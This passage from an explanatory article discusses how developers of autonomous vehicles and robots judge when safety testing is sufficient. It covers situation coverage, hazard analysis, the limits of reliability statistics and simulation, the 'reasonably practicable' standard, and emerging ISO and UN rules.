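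- whether the mission includes turning a corner
- whether an obstacle lies on the path
- whether all the waypoints are in open space or at least one is near a wall
- whether the mine has its normal lighting or is totally dark
- whether a person is present

This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. The program picks one at random, marks it in a grid, flies the simulated drone, and checks two general rules. The drone must never collide with anything, and it must slow down when it detects a person within a set distance. The program logs each violation with its position and time.

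In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to follow its route for a while and turned a corner before it hit a bar. An analyst could use this result directly to update the hazard list.

Proma and colleagues checked whether the method finds faults by planting three, which they chose using HAZOP guidewords. Earlier studies had chosen faults less systematically. The guideword "Late" led to a three-second delay in detecting people, and the drone failed to slow down. "Unintended" led to a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and the drone then hit a wall. "More" led to an increased threshold for reaching a goal, and the drone went off course and crashed. The tests revealed all three faults, but three is a small number, and the study did not compare the method with any other.

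The researchers do not report what share of the 32 situations they reached. If the generator is equally likely to pick any of them, reaching all 32 takes about 130 runs on average. They describe the coverage percentage as the number of situations tested divided by the number generated. By that definition, a program that generated and tested only eight situations would score 100 per cent, despite covering a quarter of the 32. Even testing all 32 would leave out methane and dust, which were in the domain model but not among the five features.

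### From an ESHA worksheet to a road test

Harper and Caleb-Solly proposed a similar chain that begins with ESHA. Every hazard on a worksheet should lead to at least one safety measure, and every safety measure needs a test. They therefore want analysts to write one or more test scenarios for each hazard. Engineers can then translate these scenarios into a scenario language such as Scenic and run them in a simulator.

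For the courier, the row might read "snow on the verge", with the safety measure "treat any unrecognised surface as slippery". The test would force the courier off a clear road onto a snowy verge with people beyond it. The row does not specify the courier's speed, the depth of the snow or how far away the people are. A coverage criterion can require testers to try a range of values for each, and testers can use a search to look for the worst ones.

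In 2021 the Bristol researchers were applying this approach to a driverless road vehicle. They planned to survey its route with ESHA, derive simulator tests from the survey, and use situation coverage to judge when the tests were complete. They published this as work in progress, without results, so SASSI is still better evidence that the approach works.

### What a coverage figure leaves out

Suppose the courier's developers finish the whole process and report that they have covered every situation on their list. To say how dangerous the courier is, they need different numbers. If situation *i* arises *q*ᵢ times per hour and the courier fails in it with probability *f*ᵢ, then

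failures per hour = Σ *q*ᵢ *f*ᵢ + *u*,

where *u* is the contribution of situations that nobody modelled. For a full measure of risk, the developers would also weight each term by the severity of the harm.

Here is an invented example with three situations:

| Situation | Times per hour (*q*) | Probability of failure (*f*) | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGV at a crossroads | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
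| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Courier leaves the road onto snow | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.000005 |

The total is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 hours. The snow contributes as much as the HGVs, although the courier meets it 50,000 times less often.

Coverage doesn't provide any of these numbers. If developers ran one test of each situation, they would report 100 per cent coverage, and about half the time they would also see no failures, since only the snow test is at all likely to fail. Repeating the tests gives only a rough and weak upper limit for *f*. If the courier passes ten different tests with the pedestrian, the developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than 26 per cent of the time. At 0.1 encounters per hour, it could still fail once every 39 hours.

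The remainder, *u*, can outweigh everything else. If unmodelled situations arise once in 1,000 hours and the courier fails in a tenth of them, they add 0.0001 failures per hour, five times the total in the table. Harper and Caleb-Solly likewise argue that engineers who calculate how reliable a system must be from an incomplete list of hazards will set the requirement too low.

Developers also cannot assume that a courier that passes the hardest tests will pass the rest. Testers often rely on that assumption when they choose only the most critical situations. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving systems handled a difficult situation but failed in an easier one, for example one with fewer vehicles nearby.

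### Thirty thousand hours or three billion

Developers could skip the sum and measure the overall failure rate by running the courier for a long time under realistic conditions. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why this works only for modest claims. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is

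e^(−λ*t*).

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, developers need a run without failures so long that a system with rate λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. That means

*t* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Continuous running for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years |
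| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Sifakis gives the middle row as the order of reliability that safety-critical tasks need, and thinks AI components cannot currently reach it.

Using many machines at once helps, but not enough. Private fleets in China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If all of them ran identical software for ten hours a day, they would pass 30,000 hours on the first day but take about 103 years to reach 3 billion.

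Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach one failure per billion hours. Finding the last bug would take about 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

The second is to run three separately written versions and let them vote. If each fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers' mistakes are not independent, and independence is very hard to check. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept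 a lower reliability requirement or stop expecting experiments to demonstrate the higher one.

Developers can shorten the tests if they already have good reasons to trust the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious form of Bayesian inference that combines earlier confidence with test results. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident before testing that the courier's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per hour. Even on the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief, they would need only about 8,300 hours without a failure, instead of 30,000, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per hour.

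A thorough hazard analysis and high coverage might help justify confidence that a system is safe, but there is no established way to convert a coverage percentage into a probability. Test results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested, so developers need to do at least some new road testing after they fix a fault or update the software.

Most tests in a coverage programme cannot count towards these hours, because the calculation requires situations to occur as often in testing as they do in service. A coverage programme deliberately spreads its tests more evenly across situations, and a search concentrates on the worst cases.

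### When the simulator is wrong

Ten thousand copies of a simulator, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about 3.4 years instead of 340,000, but the result would describe the simulated courier rather than the real one.

Suppose the simulator gives icy roads a friction coefficient of 0.3 when the true value is 0.1. The simulated courier, braking from 14 metres per second, stops in about 33 metres, but the real one needs about 100. Every simulated hour repeats this error, so running more hours makes the developers more confident but doesn't correct it.

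The engineers Song and colleagues interviewed described several such gaps. Simulated sensors, materials and reflections behave differently from real ones, and simplified models can leave out objects that matter. Reproducing lighting and shadows takes a lot of resources, and a mistake in perception can affect the vehicle's planning and steering. Software can also change between the laboratory and the road. One engineer said that a neural network may behave differently after developers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer.

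Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A simulator that gives the planner the exact position of every road user may be adequate for testing overtaking decisions, but it cannot test whether the cameras would have seen a cyclist. Companies deal with this by testing in stages, starting with software alone, then connecting the real electronic hardware, then testing the whole vehicle, and finally using test tracks and public roads. Each stage is slower and more expensive than the last, so it can include fewer situations.

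### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Harper and Caleb-Solly doubt that failure rates and simulation can produce strong evidence that an autonomous system is safe. They suggest claiming that the developer has reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", based on the British legal duty that shaped ESHA. This idea is often acceptable under other countries' laws too.

A developer can defend this claim by showing that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, that no better practicable means existed, or that the cause of harm lay outside the scope of the project. The standard is what a competent safety engineer would have done. The defence fails if such an engineer could plausibly have thought of a hazard or safety measure that the developer missed.

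By that standard, the courier's makers would struggle to defend overlooking snow, which any competent engineer designing a vehicle for cold weather could have thought of. They could more easily defend overlooking the ice-cream van, which was much harder to foresee.

According to Harper and Caleb-Solly, the safety case has to show objectively that the search for hazards was exhaustive, that the analysis of how the system will operate was systematic and complete, that the developer looked exhaustively for safety measures, and that it weighed the costs and benefits of each one. ESHA mainly supports the first two, though only for categories, not for every example. The last column of its worksheet records the safety measures the analysts thought of, but the developer has to do the cost-benefit analysis separately.

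The third defence, about scope, is difficult to use for autonomous machines. The makers of a robot courier that drives through suburbs cannot say that a child on the pavement was outside the scope of the project, as the makers of an industrial robot can about a child in the factory.

Automated testing probably makes the claim easier to support but also harder to satisfy. When simulation was expensive, a developer could argue that trying thousands of combinations was impracticable. If a competent engineer can now run them overnight, a developer that did not run them will have trouble arguing that it did everything practicable. Coverage helps here because it shows which listed hazards the developer did and did not test.

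Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. He shows that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce the risk.

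The claim's weakness is that it sets no upper limit on risk. A courier could be as safe as anyone can practicably make it and still injure too many people. Harper and Caleb-Solly regard the acceptable limit as a matter for legislators and politicians, since engineering analysis alone cannot settle it.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the courier's slide on the snow. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 34502, also published in 2022, describes a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving on motorways and similar roads. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020,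 centres on the safety case. None of these editions sets a percentage of situations that every developer must cover.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles includes a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and manufacturers must consider those relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, partly to revise its definition of automated valet parking.

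The new United Nations rules have two versions, one for each of two international agreements with different members. The Korea Herald reported that countries in the 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's vehicle approvals, voted for the rules unanimously. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the 1958 version as UN Regulation No. 185.

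That regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026 because the objection period in the United Nations notice had not ended. An official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

The summary of the second version in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a comprehensive safety case, in-service monitoring, and virtual, track and road testing, but does not mention a coverage percentage. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools.

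Regulators are still working out the details. Draft guidance covers normal, critical and failure situations, and how to judge a simulator's credibility. A list of topics for the next phase of the rules, also on GlobalAutoRegs, marks safety case testing and generating evidence for further consideration. A manufacturer preparing for approval therefore has to choose its own coverage criterion and persuade an assessor that it is adequate.

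### How companies decide when to stop

The July 2026 study by Song and colleagues gives some idea of how companies make that choice. The researchers interviewed nine people for about an hour each. The participants worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, seven of them for large companies, and had two to 12 years of experience with autonomous driving. The researchers identified 13 challenges in four groups.

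| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; doubtful realism of generated scenarios; databases that lack the variety of real traffic |
| Fidelity | Differences between simulation and reality; testing perception; differences between development and vehicle software |
| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that engineers cannot reproduce; difficulty retrieving data; limited time, equipment and money |
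| Deciding on safety | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned systems; lack of public benchmarks |

Participants had practical ways to improve coverage, such as adding scenarios from road data or generating new combinations with AI. But none reported an established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient.

They combined several criteria. Some compared the results of a series of tests with requirements set beforehand, or looked at coverage and performance measures. One described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. Another saw official certification scenarios as a minimum and human accident statistics as a more demanding comparison. Two relied partly on experience when the numbers were inconclusive, and two said time and resources affected how much they tested.

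These findings come from nine people's accounts of their own work, and the researchers did not inspect any company's test records. Other companies may have better methods, though later interviews produced few new themes.

Song and colleagues propose that developers begin with the safety claim they want to make, work out what evidence it needs, and then choose scenarios and test environments. Developers would add new tests based on failures and unfamiliar situations from the road. If the evidence is too weak, they can test more, redesign the system, or release it for a narrower set of conditions. The researchers have not yet tried this process in an industrial project. One participant already uses a formal diagram to link each safety claim to its evidence, but still finds it difficult to define "safe enough" for the top-level claim.
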